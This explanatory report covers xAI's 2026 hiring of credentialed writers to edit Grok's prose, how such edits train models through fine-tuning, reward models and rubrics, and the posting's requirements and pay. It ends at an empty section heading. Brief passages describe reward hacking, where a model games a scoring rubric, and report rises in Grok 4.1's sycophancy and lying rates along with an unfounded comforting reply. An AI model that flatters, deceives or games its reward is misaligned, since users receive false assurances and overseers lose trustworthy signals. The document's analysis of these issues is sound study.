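# xAI's hiring of bestselling authors to edit AI writing, and South Korea's mass-produced AI books

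## How a language model learns from edited text

In January 2026 the American company xAI advertised for "Writing Specialists" to correct and rewrite text from its chatbot, Grok. It sought published novelists, prize-winning poets, much-cited scholars and other professionals. In the same weeks, people in South Korea were arguing over books that publishers generate with AI and issue in bulk with little editing. One firm, Luminary Books, had released about 9,000 titles in 2025. No published evidence shows that either event caused the other, but both raise the question of how much human editing machine-written prose needs and who will pay for it.

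Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023. Its large language models (programs that generate text piece by piece) and the chatbot that runs on them are both called Grok. People use the chatbot through its own website and apps and on Musk's social network X. xAI merged with X in 2025. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought the combined business in February 2026 (Gizmodo, 2026), and the business became SpaceXAI in July (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*). By October, SpaceX was using a third name, SpaceX Super Intelligence or SpaceXSI (Kovar, 2026, *SpaceX Launches Grok AI Partner Program*). All three names refer to the developer of Grok. SpaceX released Grok 4.7 in September 2026 (Deutscher, 2026, *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*).

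A Writing Specialist does annotation, the industry's term for being paid to label, rate, correct or write text that a developer then uses to train or test a model. xAI calls many of its annotators "tutors".

### Why prediction is not enough

A developer first trains a model on an enormous body of text, a stage called pre-training. xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) reports that the text for that model came to more than ten trillion tokens (words or fragments of words). At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that the token that actually came next becomes a little more probable.

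That procedure gives good prose no extra weight. Each token in a Chekhov story counts the same as each token on a hotel's website, and the web has far more text of the second kind. The resulting model can continue almost any kind of text in the same style, including bad text. Given a request for a short story, it may well continue with a list of further requests, because pages of writing prompts look like that. Microsoft AI (2026) wrote that the early stages of training gave its model MAI-Thinking-1 "broad predictive competence and knowledge" but did not specify how it should behave.

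Developers filter their data for quality, which helps, but a filter can only select from existing texts. Somebody has to read the model's own sentences to identify which ones a good editor would cut.

### One edit and three ways to use it

Suppose that a user asks for a short paragraph in which a woman enters her late father's workshop. The model, in this invented example, produces the following:

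> Stepping into her father's workshop, Marta felt a wave of emotions wash over her. The air was thick with the scent of sawdust and memories. Every tool told a story, a silent testament to a life of hard work. She knew that, in some way, he was still there with her.

An editor sends back this:

> Her father had left a chair leg glued and clamped in the vice. The glue had been dry since March. Marta loosened the handle a quarter turn, then tightened it again.

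The editor cut the passage from 51 words to 31 and replaced all the statements about feelings with a mention of one unfinished job. The editor also cut the word "workshop", which another editor might want to restore.

A developer can use the revision as a target for fine-tuning, further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The arithmetic is the same as in pre-training. The training program gives the model the user's request and the editor's text up to some word, then checks the probability the model assigns to the editor's next word. For example, after "since March. Marta" the model might give "felt" a probability of 0.2 and the editor's word, "loosened", only 0.001. The loss, the penalty that training is meant to reduce, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability of the editor's word, which here is −ln 0.001, or about 6.9. If training raised that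 probability to 0.01, the loss would fall to 4.6. The program adds up the losses over the whole revision and adjusts the model's weights slightly to lower the total.

Training on one 31-word edit barely changes the model, but training on thousands of edits by people who cut the same sort of sentence can change how likely it is to write such sentences in similar scenes. This training doesn't use the model's own draft, so nothing in it indicates that anybody objected to "a silent testament". A developer can include the draft in the request, which trains the model to turn drafts into revisions.

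The same two paragraphs also make a preference pair: two versions of a text, with a record of which one a person judged better. Here the developer trains a second model, the reward model, which reads a request and a text and outputs a single number. To connect those numbers with the editor's choice, developers commonly use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison:

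P(edit preferred) = σ(r_edit − r_original), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The two r's are the scores, and σ converts their difference into a probability between 0 and 1. If the reward model gives the revision 1.2 and the draft 0.2, the difference is 1 and the probability is about 0.73. The loss is again a negative logarithm, −ln 0.73, or about 0.31. If the scores were reversed, the probability would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31. Training raises the revision's score relative to the draft's with a force equal to one minus the probability, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. The force is therefore greatest when the reward model scores the draft furthest above the editor's revision. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the scores, 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same result as 1.2 and 0.2.

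The formula helps in interpreting developers' announcements. xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025) reports that the new model beat its predecessor in 64.78% of blind paired comparisons on live traffic, which corresponds to an average score gap of about 0.61, rather smaller than the gap in the workshop example. xAI also calls its 31-point lead over the best rival on LMArena, a public site where visitors vote between two anonymous answers, "commanding". LMArena's Elo points use the same curve in different units, and a 31-point lead means that the leader should win about 54 comparisons in 100.

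A reward model writes nothing itself. It changes the writing model through reinforcement learning, in which the writing model produces answers and a program adjusts its weights according to their scores. In one common version the writing model produces several drafts for the same request. Suppose four drafts of the workshop scene score 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1.2. Their average is 0.5. The program makes the word choices in the last draft more probable, in proportion to its lead of 0.7, makes those in the first two less probable, and leaves the third about where it was. It then repeats this with other requests, many thousands of times. To stop the writing model from drifting into nonsense that happens to score well, developers usually subtract a penalty and maximise

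average score − β × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β sets the price of moving. (Some methods skip the reward model and adjust the writing model on the pairs directly.) This stage has grown expensive. xAI said that it spent ten times as much computing power on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3, a figure that Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, singled out from the launch.

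The reward model scores these drafts in place of an editor, so no editor has to read them. This saves editors' work but is also the method's weak point.

The third use takes longer to prepare. Someone studies a few hundred edits, identifies the changes the editors make repeatedly, and turns them into a marking scheme, which developers call a rubric. A grading model, usually a general language model with the rubric in its instructions, then marks new text against it. A rubric based on edits like the one above might read as follows.

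| Criterion | Marks available | Draft | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names no feeling that the action could show | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Has a detail that belongs to this room and no other | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Does not end by explaining what the scene means | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Says where the scene takes place | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The draft earns 1 mark out of 5 and the revision earns 4. Those totals can be used in reinforcement learning exactly as the reward model's scores were. People can read a marking scheme, argue about it and correct a line of it, which nobody can do with a reward model's weights. It also lets a little expert time produce many scores. But it contains only what its author managed to put into words, and much of what a good editor does is hard to describe.

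xAI has used something close to this third method for style. It says that for Grok 4.1 it took the reinforcement learning system behind Grok 4 and turned it on "style, personality, helpfulness, and alignment", with advanced reasoning models acting as reward models. Such qualities have no answer key, unlike a sum or a computer program, so something has to supply a judgment. xAI does not publish the criteria those models applied, or say whether people wrote them. It then measured the result partly on a creative writing benchmark of 32 prompts, each run three times, which scores stories by rubric and by head-to-head comparison. When the training and the test both rest on models' opinions of prose, a high score is weak evidence about human readers. The live-traffic comparison is better evidence, although a preference between two chatbot answers is some way from a judgment on a short story.

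### How training on human judgments fails

Suppose 100 editors compare the workshop pair, and 60 prefer the revision while 40 prefer the draft. The score gap that best fits those votes is ln(60/40), or about 0.41. The gap would be the same if all 100 editors were nearly undecided, or if 60 editors of literary fiction firmly preferred the revision and 40 editors of popular romance firmly preferred the draft because their readers want to know what Marta felt. A single score cannot distinguish between these cases. Reinforcement learning then moves the model toward the majority's taste, whoever the reader is. Developers can reduce this problem by recording the genre and intended audience with each judgment. xAI's advertisement divided the work into twelve writing specialities, which is at least compatible with this approach.

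An editor's habits can also spread much further than the editor intended, because the same weights produce short stories, business letters and first-aid instructions. Leaving things unsaid suits Marta, but it would spoil a letter of condolence, and a safety leaflet that leaves readers to infer the danger is worse than a dull one. Whether the model applies a lesson only where it fits depends on how varied the training examples are and whether the request makes the occasion clear. This training can also make the model's writing less varied. A model that gets its best scores with one kind of paragraph will produce that kind more often, so some of the sameness people notice in chatbot prose probably comes from this stage of training and not from the web.

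xAI has set its house style partly through written policy. Workers quoted in BusinessGhana's *Inside Grok's war on woke* described a training document that new tutors had to review, with ten points to prioritise when rating Grok's answers. The points included "Be witty and humorous" and "do not moralize, preach, or judge". Such instructions exist because they make raters more consistent, but they also make the ratings reflect the company's taste at least as much as the tutors'.

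Researchers worry most that the model will learn whatever scores well, which may not be good writing. The revised workshop paragraph differs from the draft in a dozen ways. It is shorter, mentions a month, contains a tool, and ends with a small gesture that the character takes back. The reward model is trained only on the verdict, and any of these features could explain it. If the reward model gives higher scores for the gesture, reinforcement learning will make the gesture more common, because the method tries things and keeps what raises the score. Soon, characters in every story will turn a handle and then turn it back. This is usually called reward hacking. It can happen with marking schemes too. For example, a model can satisfy the fourth criterion in the table by opening every scene with "In the workshop".

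xAI's own showcase for Grok 4.1 contains what may be a mild case. A user writes, in one line, that they miss their cat so much it hurts. The older Grok offered sympathy and asked for a favourite memory. The new reply is about twice as long and more vivid, and it tells the user: "You gave them a good life, and they knew it." The user had said nothing about the cat's life, or even that the cat was dead (both versions assumed so). The sentence is warm and specific, and it has no basis. Raters may well prefer it anyway.

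xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) gives some reason to suspect that training a model for style also teaches it to please users. It reports a sycophancy test in which a user asks a factual question and suggests a wrong answer. Grok 4 went along with the user at a rate of 0.07. Grok 4.1, which xAI had optimised for style and personality, did so at 0.19 when it reasoned before answering and 0.23 when it did not. On a separate honesty test, the rate of lying rose from 0.43 to 0.49 with reasoning and 0.46 without. These increases are what one would expect from a model that has learned to please, but they do not prove that the style training was responsible. xAI gives no cause for them and says it trained the model specifically against both faults, and other things may have changed between the two versions.

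### What xAI has disclosed about its human data

xAI has always been open about using people to help train Grok. In its card for the first version, Grok-1, it named the internet and "the data provided by our AI Tutors" as its two sources of training data, as quoted by The Pratt Perspective in *Grok AI*. The Grok 4.1 card from November 2025 is the most informative about method. In it, xAI lists data from "users or contractors" among the material for pre-training, and supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on human feedback, verifiable rewards and model-based graders for the later stage. These cover all three uses of the workshop edit, but the card does not connect any of them with prose.

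Later cards are vaguer. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) and SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* use the phrase "human and synthetic reward signals" without giving the proportions. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) repeats the phrase and adds that the company used Grok 4.5 models to generate fine-tuning examples in science, software engineering and office work, and other models to screen out the faulty ones. In those fields, an earlier Grok had taken over much of the work of writing examples from people. The card's account of training does not mention literary or general prose.

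European Union law obliges developers to publish a summary of their training data. The July 2026 version of xAI's summary mentioned contractors but not tutors. Five weeks later, SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), updated to cover Grok 4.6, added that the company creates training data "through employees and tutors where suitable existing data is not available". It also said that tutors had used the company's own models to produce text and audio conversations for training. These conversations are both human and synthetic data, since a tutor steers them and a model writes them. Grok also trains on company data, which is why Musk told SpaceX's staff in August that they would be its "parents", as Hong (2026) reported in *‘It will inherit your thoughts’*.

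Job advertisements describe the daily work more fully than the technical documents do. xAI's *Writing Specialist*, the January posting, sought people to "label, annotate, and refine AI-generated text". The labels could be used to train a reward model, and the refined text could be a fine-tuning target or the preferred version in a preference pair. SpaceXSI's *AI Tutor* (2026), a September posting for humanities scholars, asks for "exemplary responses" and help designing rubrics, which are inputs to the first and third methods. It specifies that the job involves scholarly judgment, not creative writing.

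The *xAI Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models gave xAI zero for disclosing how it acquires data, including whether people create or annotate any of it. The European summaries have since provided part of the answer, but without quantities. xAI has not disclosed how many annotators work on Grok's prose, how many edits they have made or how much weight those edits carry in training. It has also not said whether the Writing Specialists' revisions became fine-tuning targets, preference pairs or marking schemes, or which version of Grok first learned from them. It has published no test of whether their work improved Grok's writing, though academic researchers have run such tests with professional writers and other models.

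## The xAI posting for writing specialists

xAI's advertisement is the best public evidence of whose judgment the company wanted for Grok's prose and what it would pay for it. The company put the job online around 8 January 2026. A copy that the job site Jobright stored on 9 January shows xAI's listing as one day old. xAI has changed the text at least three times since then, and some accounts of the job differ because their writers read different versions.

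### An editor's job with an author's entry test

xAI's January posting listed five duties for the Writing Specialists. They would label, annotate and refine Grok's output in the company's own software, and use their expertise to produce "high-quality curated data". They would also devise tasks with engineers, help make the annotation tools more efficient, and switch to other work when necessary, including work unrelated to writing.

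Most of this is editing, but editing was not one of the twelve specialities, which were creative fiction, game, technical, nonfiction, journalistic, web, grant, legal, medical, academic and poetry writing, plus copywriting. xAI did ask all applicants for editorial skill and the ability to critique AI-generated text, but the evidence it demanded was mostly of authorship. Someone who had edited prize-winning novels but written none would have failed the fiction test. The ability to teach or critique writing in a group was only preferred. Many good writers are poor editors of other people's work, and a novelist's sales don't show whether they can explain what is wrong with a sentence.

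Applicants in creative fiction needed any two of these five credentials:

- a verified deal for a novel with a major publishing house, such as one of the "Big Five" that dominate English-language trade publishing
- sales of more than 50,000 novels, not counting free promotions
- ten or more short stories in major outlets, such as *The New Yorker* or the science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*
- recognition from a major award, such as a place among the finalists for the Hugo or the Nebula, both prizes for science fiction and fantasy
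- critical acclaim, such as a starred review in *Kirkus* or *Publishers Weekly*, or a feature in *Library Journal* or the *New York Times Book Review*

Applicants needed two of five credentials, and only one of the five was a sales figure, so they did not have to be bestselling authors. A first novel from a large publisher and a starred review would have been enough, even if the book sold only 900 copies. A self-published romance writer with half a million sales would have needed another credential, perhaps an award. Excluding free promotions from sales mostly affects such writers, who often give e-books away to attract readers.

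Scholars needed a PhD in a relevant field, at least five years of academic writing, a public portfolio, and a record of publication. For the publication record, xAI listed articles in top journals, books with reputable presses, more than 500 citations on Google Scholar, "or an h-index of 10 or higher", which means at least ten publications with at least ten citations each. The "or" probably means that articles in top journals were enough without either the citation count or the h-index.

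The two requirements are quite different. A scholar with one famous paper can have 500 citations and an h-index of 1, while an h-index of 10 takes as few as 100 citations if they are spread evenly over ten papers. Neither is a good measure of how well someone writes. Researchers cite papers for their findings, even when they are badly written, and citations build up much faster in medicine than in history.

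The posting set its strictest requirements for poets. They needed an advanced degree in creative writing, literature or a related subject, while novelists could qualify without any degree. Poets also needed a history of awards, fellowships or residencies, and publications showing mastery of traditional forms "from haiku to sonnet to villanelle" (a nineteen-line poem with two repeating lines). In addition, they needed at least one of the following: a collection from a major press, poems in a magazine such as *Poetry*, an award such as the National Book Award, or a fellowship from the Guggenheim Foundation or the National Endowment for the Arts.

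xAI then added a note asking poets who had published mainly free verse to stay away. Free verse has no regular metre or rhyme, and a great deal of the poetry that wins the prizes on xAI's list is written that way. xAI's stated reason was that the job required "a deep understanding of classical forms and poetic techniques". There may have been a practical reason too. Anyone can check whether a villanelle has nineteen lines and repeats the right ones, and a developer can put that check into a marking scheme. Free verse offers nothing so easy to mark. If that was the motive, xAI chose its poets partly for the convenience of the grading, and it is not obvious that people who ask Grok for a poem want a villanelle.

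The other nine specialities had these requirements:

| Speciality | Experience and education | Other proof |
|---|---|---|
| Game writing | 5 years | Credits in notable games; a portfolio with branching stories and dialogue |
| Technical writing | 5 years; bachelor's degree | A professional certificate; documents with a large effect, such as 20% fewer support requests |
| Nonfiction | 5 years | At least three successful books; a portfolio; awards, funding or membership of a professional body |
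| Journalism | 5 years; bachelor's degree | Bylines in major outlets such as the *New York Times* or the BBC |
| Copywriting | 5 years; bachelor's degree | Campaigns with measured results, such as a 30% rise in the share of readers who respond |
| Web writing | 5 years; bachelor's degree | Growth in search traffic; marketing certificates |
| Grant writing | 5 years; bachelor's degree | More than $1 million raised; at least half of applications successful |
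| Legal writing | Law degree; 5 years of practice or teaching | A portfolio of legal research and writing |
| Medical writing | 5 years; master's degree in the life sciences or a related field | At least two peer-reviewed publications |

In the commercial fields, xAI asked for evidence that the writing had the intended effect on readers, such as fewer calls to the help desk or more money raised. It relied on the judgment of juries, editors and universities for poetry and academic prose. The difference is understandable, since poetry has no comparable measure of results, but it means xAI was hiring for two kinds of expertise under one job title.

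Every credential had to be verifiable through a web address, a book's ISBN or an award site. Work under a non-disclosure agreement did not count, and xAI would automatically reject applicants who claimed it and bar them from applying again. The rule keeps out impostors, but it also excludes some relevant experience. Ghostwriters usually can't name the books they wrote, although writing convincingly in another person's voice is close to what Grok has to do. Games writers whose best work is unreleased have the same problem, as do many people who have trained models for other companies.

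### Four versions in eleven months

The job drew little notice at first. xAI reposted it on about 28 January, and a copy from the next day still has no requirements for screenwriters. By 1 February, the Indian news site Odisha Bytes had published a report, *Elon Musk’s xAI Hiring Writing Specialists To Train Grok AI chatbot*, that mentions screenplays. xAI therefore seems to have added screenwriting to the creative fiction speciality in the last days of January, which kept the number of specialities at twelve.

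xAI required screenwriters to have only one of these credentials: writing credits on two feature films from major distributors, writing credits on ten television episodes, ten million views on a service like YouTube, or a nomination or finalist's place in a major competition. Unlike novelists, they could therefore qualify on audience figures alone.

The posting drew wide attention at about the same time. The A.V. Club's *xAI is hiring the world's most overqualified "AI writing" babysitters* described it as "making the rounds on the internet this weekend" and quoted the screenwriting test, which suggests the weekend of 31 January. The Bangladeshi Daily Star's *xAI is hiring 'Writing Specialists', offering $125/hour* seems to be based on the earlier text. It doesn't mention screenwriters, and it reports that xAI offers no benefits "for this part-time role".

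That last detail is a misreading. In the first version, xAI expected staff to work full-time hours, from 9:00 to 5:30, on Pacific time for two weeks of training and then in their own time zone. Its statement that it did not offer benefits "for part-time roles" was a general rule about part-time staff. In the second version, xAI opened the work to part-timers and contractors and replaced that statement. It wrote that benefits vary with the type of employment, and that eligible US positions include health insurance, a retirement plan and paid sick leave. It did not say whether part-timers had become eligible.

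| Version | US pay per hour | Main differences |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | $40–125 | Fixed hours; no benefits for part-time staff; no screenwriters |
| After 29 January | $40–125 | Test for screenwriters; full-time, part-time or contract work |
| By 11 March | $45–125 | Contractors choose their own hours, on average at least ten a week on most projects |
| By 24 November | $35–75 | Six-month post; ten specialities; literary credentials preferred but not required |

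xAI therefore used both lower limits, $40 and $45. Press reports that give $40 match the first two versions of the posting, and xAI had raised the limit to $45 by 11 March. A late-March copy on the job site Built In shows $40 at the top of the page and $45 in xAI's text, probably because the site had not updated its own summary.

The end of the original posting is harder to date. Another job site, Jobera, recorded xAI's listing from 26 March to 10 May. Zero G Talent, which runs a job board, reports that in May Musk announced xAI would cease to exist as a separate company and the Grok team was restructured. On 3 June, *xAI Freezes Specialist Hiring for Grok Chatbot Amid Regulatory Pressure* (Miller, 2026) reported that the company had stopped recruiting specialists to train Grok while still hiring in other departments. The article fits these dates, but it is the only source for the freeze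 and appeared on a minor investment site, so it deserves some caution. By late August the job board of the venture capital firm 8VC showed the job as closed, but that notice is on a copy of the January text and may mean only that xAI had replaced an old listing.

The job was online again, or still online, in November as SpaceXSI's *AI Tutor, Writing*. The posting has the same job number as the March listing and asks for the same kind of work at a much lower rate. It no longer lists legal or medical writing. Applicants need excellent English and five years of professional writing in one speciality, or equivalent proof of impact. Novel deals, substantial sales and awards are now examples of preferred strengths. SpaceXSI has removed the note about free verse and the threat to bar people who cite confidential work, but it still prefers poets to show "formal range". The application form asks for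 evidence of qualifications and two writing samples of up to 1,000 words each.

SpaceXSI has not explained the changes, and nothing it has published shows the reason for them. The company may have had too few qualified applicants in the spring, or so many applicants that it could offer less. It may also have found that prize-winners were no better at the work than other experienced writers.

### What the hourly rate comes to

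Working forty hours a week for a year comes to 2,080 paid hours. At $40 to $125 an hour, a specialist would earn $83,200 to $260,000 before tax, or $93,600 at the March minimum of $45. The November rate is equivalent to $72,800 to $156,000 a year, but the post lasts six months, so the specialist would earn half that without an extension.

Most authors earn far less from writing. The Authors Guild (2023), the largest professional organisation for writers in the United States, surveyed 5,699 published authors about their incomes in 2022. The median full-time author made $10,000 from books and $20,000 from all author-related work, which includes teaching, editing, speaking and journalism. Spread over a 2,080-hour year, $20,000 is $9.62 an hour. Here is how long someone on xAI's original minimum would have taken to earn the median income of each group:

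| Authors in the 2022 survey | Median income from books and related work | Hours at $40 |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time, romance | $37,000 | 925 |
| Full-time, graphic novels | $25,000 | 625 |
| Full-time, all kinds | $20,000 | 500 |
| Full-time, mystery and thrillers | $15,010 | 375 |
| Full-time, literary fiction | $13,500 | 338 |
| Full-time, biography | $9,200 | 230 |
| All authors, including part-time | $5,000 | 125 |

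The median literary novelist's annual income thus equals about eight and a half weeks of annotation at the lowest rate. Even part-time contract work, at ten hours a week and $45 an hour, would bring in $23,400 a year. That is more than the median full-time author makes from all writing-related work, and it would leave most of the week free for a book. However, a contractor would normally pay for their own health insurance, and xAI did not promise a steady ten hours.

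British authors are no better off. CREATe, a copyright research centre at the University of Glasgow, found that people whose main occupation is writing earned a median of £7,000 from it in 2022. The median in 2006 was £12,330, or £17,608 adjusted for inflation, so earnings fell by about 60% in real terms. xAI told applicants outside the United States their pay range only during recruitment, so it is impossible to say whether the job would have made up for the fall.

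These comparisons make the offer look somewhat better than it is. The survey figures are four years old, and prices have risen since. The median author in them would also probably not have passed the test. A novelist who has sold 50,000 copies and makes $2 on each (an invented but plausible figure) has earned $100,000, or $85,000 after an agent's usual 15%. That is about the same as a year at xAI's original minimum. A writer who sells that many copies of every book would gain little from the lower end of the range, though one who got in with one admired novel and one starred review might gain a lot. Scholars, lawyers and medical writers mostly live on salaries, so authors' earnings are the wrong comparison for them.

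The offer looks less generous when compared with the pay of employed writers. In the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed full time* (2026), the median full-time salaried writer or author earned $1,439 a week in 2025, which is $74,828 a year or about $36 an hour. The 2024 figure was $1,618 a week, or just over $40 an hour. Although the median varies from year to year, xAI's original minimum was roughly what an ordinary salaried writer makes, and SpaceXSI's $35 is slightly less, so only the upper part of the range paid extra for distinction.

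xAI also never disclosed which specialities could reach $125. It wrote that pay depended on speciality as well as on experience, skills, education and location. Lawyers and medical writers can command more than poets elsewhere, and the maximum fell to $75 in the version without them. That is consistent with the highest rates having been meant for those two groups, though the general cut in pay and requirements could explain the fall equally well.

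Two other advertisements from 8 January offered more than the $40 an hour at the bottom of xAI's range for award-winning novelists. xAI's *Model Behavior Tutor* (2026) offered $50 to $70 an hour for work on Grok's style, taste and aesthetics. *Writers and Authors* (2026), from the job platform Handshake, offered US writers a flat $80 an hour to train AI on contract.

### Whether writers would be training their replacement

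The best-known objection came from Gizmodo. Its article *xAI Wants to Hire Award-Winning Writers* conceded that seeking the most experienced people made some sense, but called the offer "pretty insulting" because xAI was asking some of the most talented writers in their fields to train a tool "that's supposed to replace them for as little as $40 per hour". Gizmodo also thought that very few people could meet the requirements. Very few writers have published ten stories in *The New Yorker*, but more have a deal with a large publisher and a good review, since large publishers release new novels every week.

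The A.V. Club was ruder. It took the job to be mostly fixing "AI text when it sounds bad" and pictured xAI turning away Walt Whitman, the nineteenth-century master of free verse. It also argued that people whose careers are devoted to making human expertise unnecessary can't recognise it themselves, so they fall back on prizes and degrees. The requirements lend this some support, since several measure reputation and none measures whether a person can improve a paragraph. But a company that receives thousands of applications has to filter them somehow, and checking a prize is quick.

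Both articles report or express general scorn, but neither quotes a working novelist, poet or screenwriter. No named author is known to have responded publicly to the posting, so the mockery shouldn't be taken as the profession's view. Some writers may have objected to the employer more than to the pay. Gizmodo noted that Grok had praised Hitler in 2025 and that people had recently used it to make sexual images of women and girls without their consent.

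No report from January or February 2026 has turned up that connected the posting with South Korea's dispute over AI books. The two coincided.

One defence of the offer is that someone who lives on the $13,500 a year cited above from literary fiction and related work would not necessarily be insulted by $83,200, even for dull work. Writers have always taken other jobs to pay for their books, and this one uses what they know. By posting the job, xAI also in effect admitted that, despite its enormous computing resources, it still needed people with trained judgment to tell it which prose was good. The offer of $40 an hour is some reassurance for anyone who feared that nobody would pay for such judgment any more.

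But the wage comparison leaves out part of the complaint. Unlike a tutor's hour with one student, a Writing Specialist's edits can go on shaping every story Grok writes long after the specialist has left, because a reward model trained on them can score millions of drafts. A novelist's royalties rise with the number of copies sold, but the company did not mention royalties, credit or any other share in later use in any version of the posting. By August, Musk was predicting that AI would bring in 99% of SpaceX's revenue in the coming years (Fortune, 2026). If he is even roughly right, $35 to $75 an hour is little to pay for a lasting improvement to the product.

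The writer who takes the job collects the fee, while any loss of work caused by a better Grok is spread across everyone who writes for a living. A writer who refuses on principle loses the money and barely slows xAI down, since someone else will take the job. It is therefore sensible for an individual to accept an offer that writers as a group might want to turn down, so comparing the fee with one author's income doesn't address Gizmodo's objection.

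The threat of replacement must differ between the specialities. A business that pays for product descriptions or web pages wants serviceable text and can switch to a chatbot immediately, whereas readers of a well-known novelist want that novelist's next book. The copywriters and web writers on xAI's list therefore had more reason to worry than the Hugo finalists who got most of the press attention. Pay that looks generous beside a literary income may also not be worth it to a copywriter with a steady salary.

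### Who took the job

Nobody outside the company seems to know which writers it hired, or how many. The closest figure is in Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026), which reports that xAI's human data team included hundreds of experts in June, when an internal note announced that Jack Garabedian, an engineer from SpaceX's satellite internet service, would take over the team from Diego Pasini. The experts trained Grok in subjects "from finance to science", but the article doesn't give the number of writers.

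No novelist, poet or screenwriter has publicly said they worked as a Writing Specialist. Confidentiality or embarrassment may have kept them quiet, or xAI may not have recruited any. The advertisement shows what xAI wanted in January 2026, and the lower requirements in November suggest that it later settled for less qualified writers, but neither shows that a bestselling author edited Grok's writing.

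## Other experts hired to train AI models

xAI had spent four months replacing general annotators with specialists when it advertised for Writing Specialists in January 2026. The generalists had moved between projects and reviewed long-form writing, among other things, so xAI had people judging Grok's prose well before it sought Hugo finalists. Most other AI developers buy such work from outside firms that hire people by the project, and the most detailed accounts by writers are about those firms.

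### From generalists to specialists at xAI

xAI dismissed at least 500 annotators on Friday 12 September 2025, according to Business Insider's *Inside xAI's tumultuous month*. Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk's Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* (2025) quotes the company's message to them: "we no longer need most generalist AI tutor positions". The same evening xAI announced on X that it would enlarge its specialist team tenfold. On Monday Diego Pasini, who had just taken over the annotators, promised those who remained a 10% raise and said there would be no more cuts. A few hours later the company dismissed over 100 more. Membership of xAI's Slack, its internal messaging service, fell from more than 1,500 to about 900 in four days.

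Just before the cuts, staff took tests in subjects ranging from coding and safety to "Shitposters and Doomscrollers". For that last one, they ranked posts on X from "Weak" to "Banger". They had less than 24 hours to finish, and the dismissals began on the day the tests were due, which left very little time to mark them carefully.

Pasini told staff that the annotation team would grow to ten times its size, which would have meant about 9,000 people. The following June it still had only hundreds. xAI did raise its rates at first. Business Insider found specialist jobs advertised at $45 to $100 an hour, where earlier annotation jobs had offered $35 to $65. These are some of the posts that followed:

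| Date in 2026 | Subject | Whom the company wanted | US pay per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 January | Style, taste and aesthetics | Widely read people with experience of academic editing or copywriting | $50–70 |
| 8 January | Rigour and truthfulness | Published analysts with a good forecasting record | $50–70 |
| 4 April | Marketing and communications | People with five years' practical experience | $45–100 |
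| 4 September | Humanities | People with deep knowledge of one field, preferably with a PhD | $35–75 |
| After the change of name to SpaceXSI | Software engineering | Software engineers | $40–100 |

The style job was closer to ordinary editing than the Writing Specialist job was. xAI required professional experience in editing or copywriting and treated published fiction, essays or criticism as a bonus, whereas its requirements for the Writing Specialist had mostly concerned authorship. The tutor would rank and rewrite Grok's answers, pick training texts from literature and other good prose, and remove clichés, corporate language and "low-status signaling". Applicants had to recognise "cheap" and "expensive" prose on sight, a rather particular taste that some people who use chatbots for everyday writing will not share.

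For the truthfulness job, xAI asked for a strong record on a forecasting site such as Metaculus, where users predict future events. Anyone can later check those predictions against what happened, which isn't possible with an editor's taste.

Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Hiring Credit Experts, Bankers to Teach Grok Finance* (2026) described March postings for bankers, portfolio managers, traders and credit analysts to teach Grok financial modelling, including work on distressed debt and mortgage-backed securities. xAI's *Business Expert* (2026) advertised an April job covering brand strategy, market research and plans for handling a public relations crisis. xAI also advertised on the South Korean recruitment site Wanted for a writer to keep Grok's personality witty and "never cringeworthy", and would accept views, shares and likes as proof of talent.

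The humanities job excludes creative writing, although its fields include literature and poetry. Humanities tutors check whether Grok has dated a poem correctly, misused a source or claimed more than the evidence supports, while writing tutors judge the quality of Grok's own poems. SpaceXSI offers humanities scholars a minimum of $35, the same as xAI's lowest rate before the 2025 dismissals, and its maximum is only $10 above the old one. Most of the extra pay for specialists had disappeared within a year, at least in the humanities.

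### The team after the SpaceX takeover

Specialists' jobs at xAI were no more secure than generalists'. The company made more layoffs in early March 2026, affecting both training staff and other employees. Jack Schwaiger, who ran training in medicine, law and science, left in April, and Jeffrey Weichsel, the head of finance training, also left. Bhowmik (2026), in *Elon Musk's xAI Reportedly Pauses Hiring For Grok 'AI Tutors'*, attributes these details to Bloomberg.

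Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026) is a better source for the June hiring freeze than the article on a minor investment site cited earlier. Published on 3 June, it cites people with knowledge of the matter, who expected the pause to be temporary and said that the human resources department could not keep up with the number of applicants. This makes it more likely that a surplus of applicants explains the lower pay in November.

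Jack Garabedian replaced Pasini days later. His earlier work included Starlink's deployment in Ukraine, according to the Daily Tribune (2026). By 22 July the company was recruiting again. xAI's *Onboarding & Training Specialist* (2026) described a job preparing new tutors so that the team could "scale rapidly". The August posting, xAI's *Human Data Manager* (2026), was for a manager who would use AI agents to measure how much each set of human data improves the company's models. If the manager does that, SpaceXSI will know whether its writers' edits are worth the money, though people outside the company may not.

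The AI group was still cutting jobs in November. The Information's *Elon Musk's AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team* reported that it had laid off about 60 people who worked on Grok's image and video tool. There are no reports that tutors were among them, and the writing job was open that month.

### Firms that supply annotators

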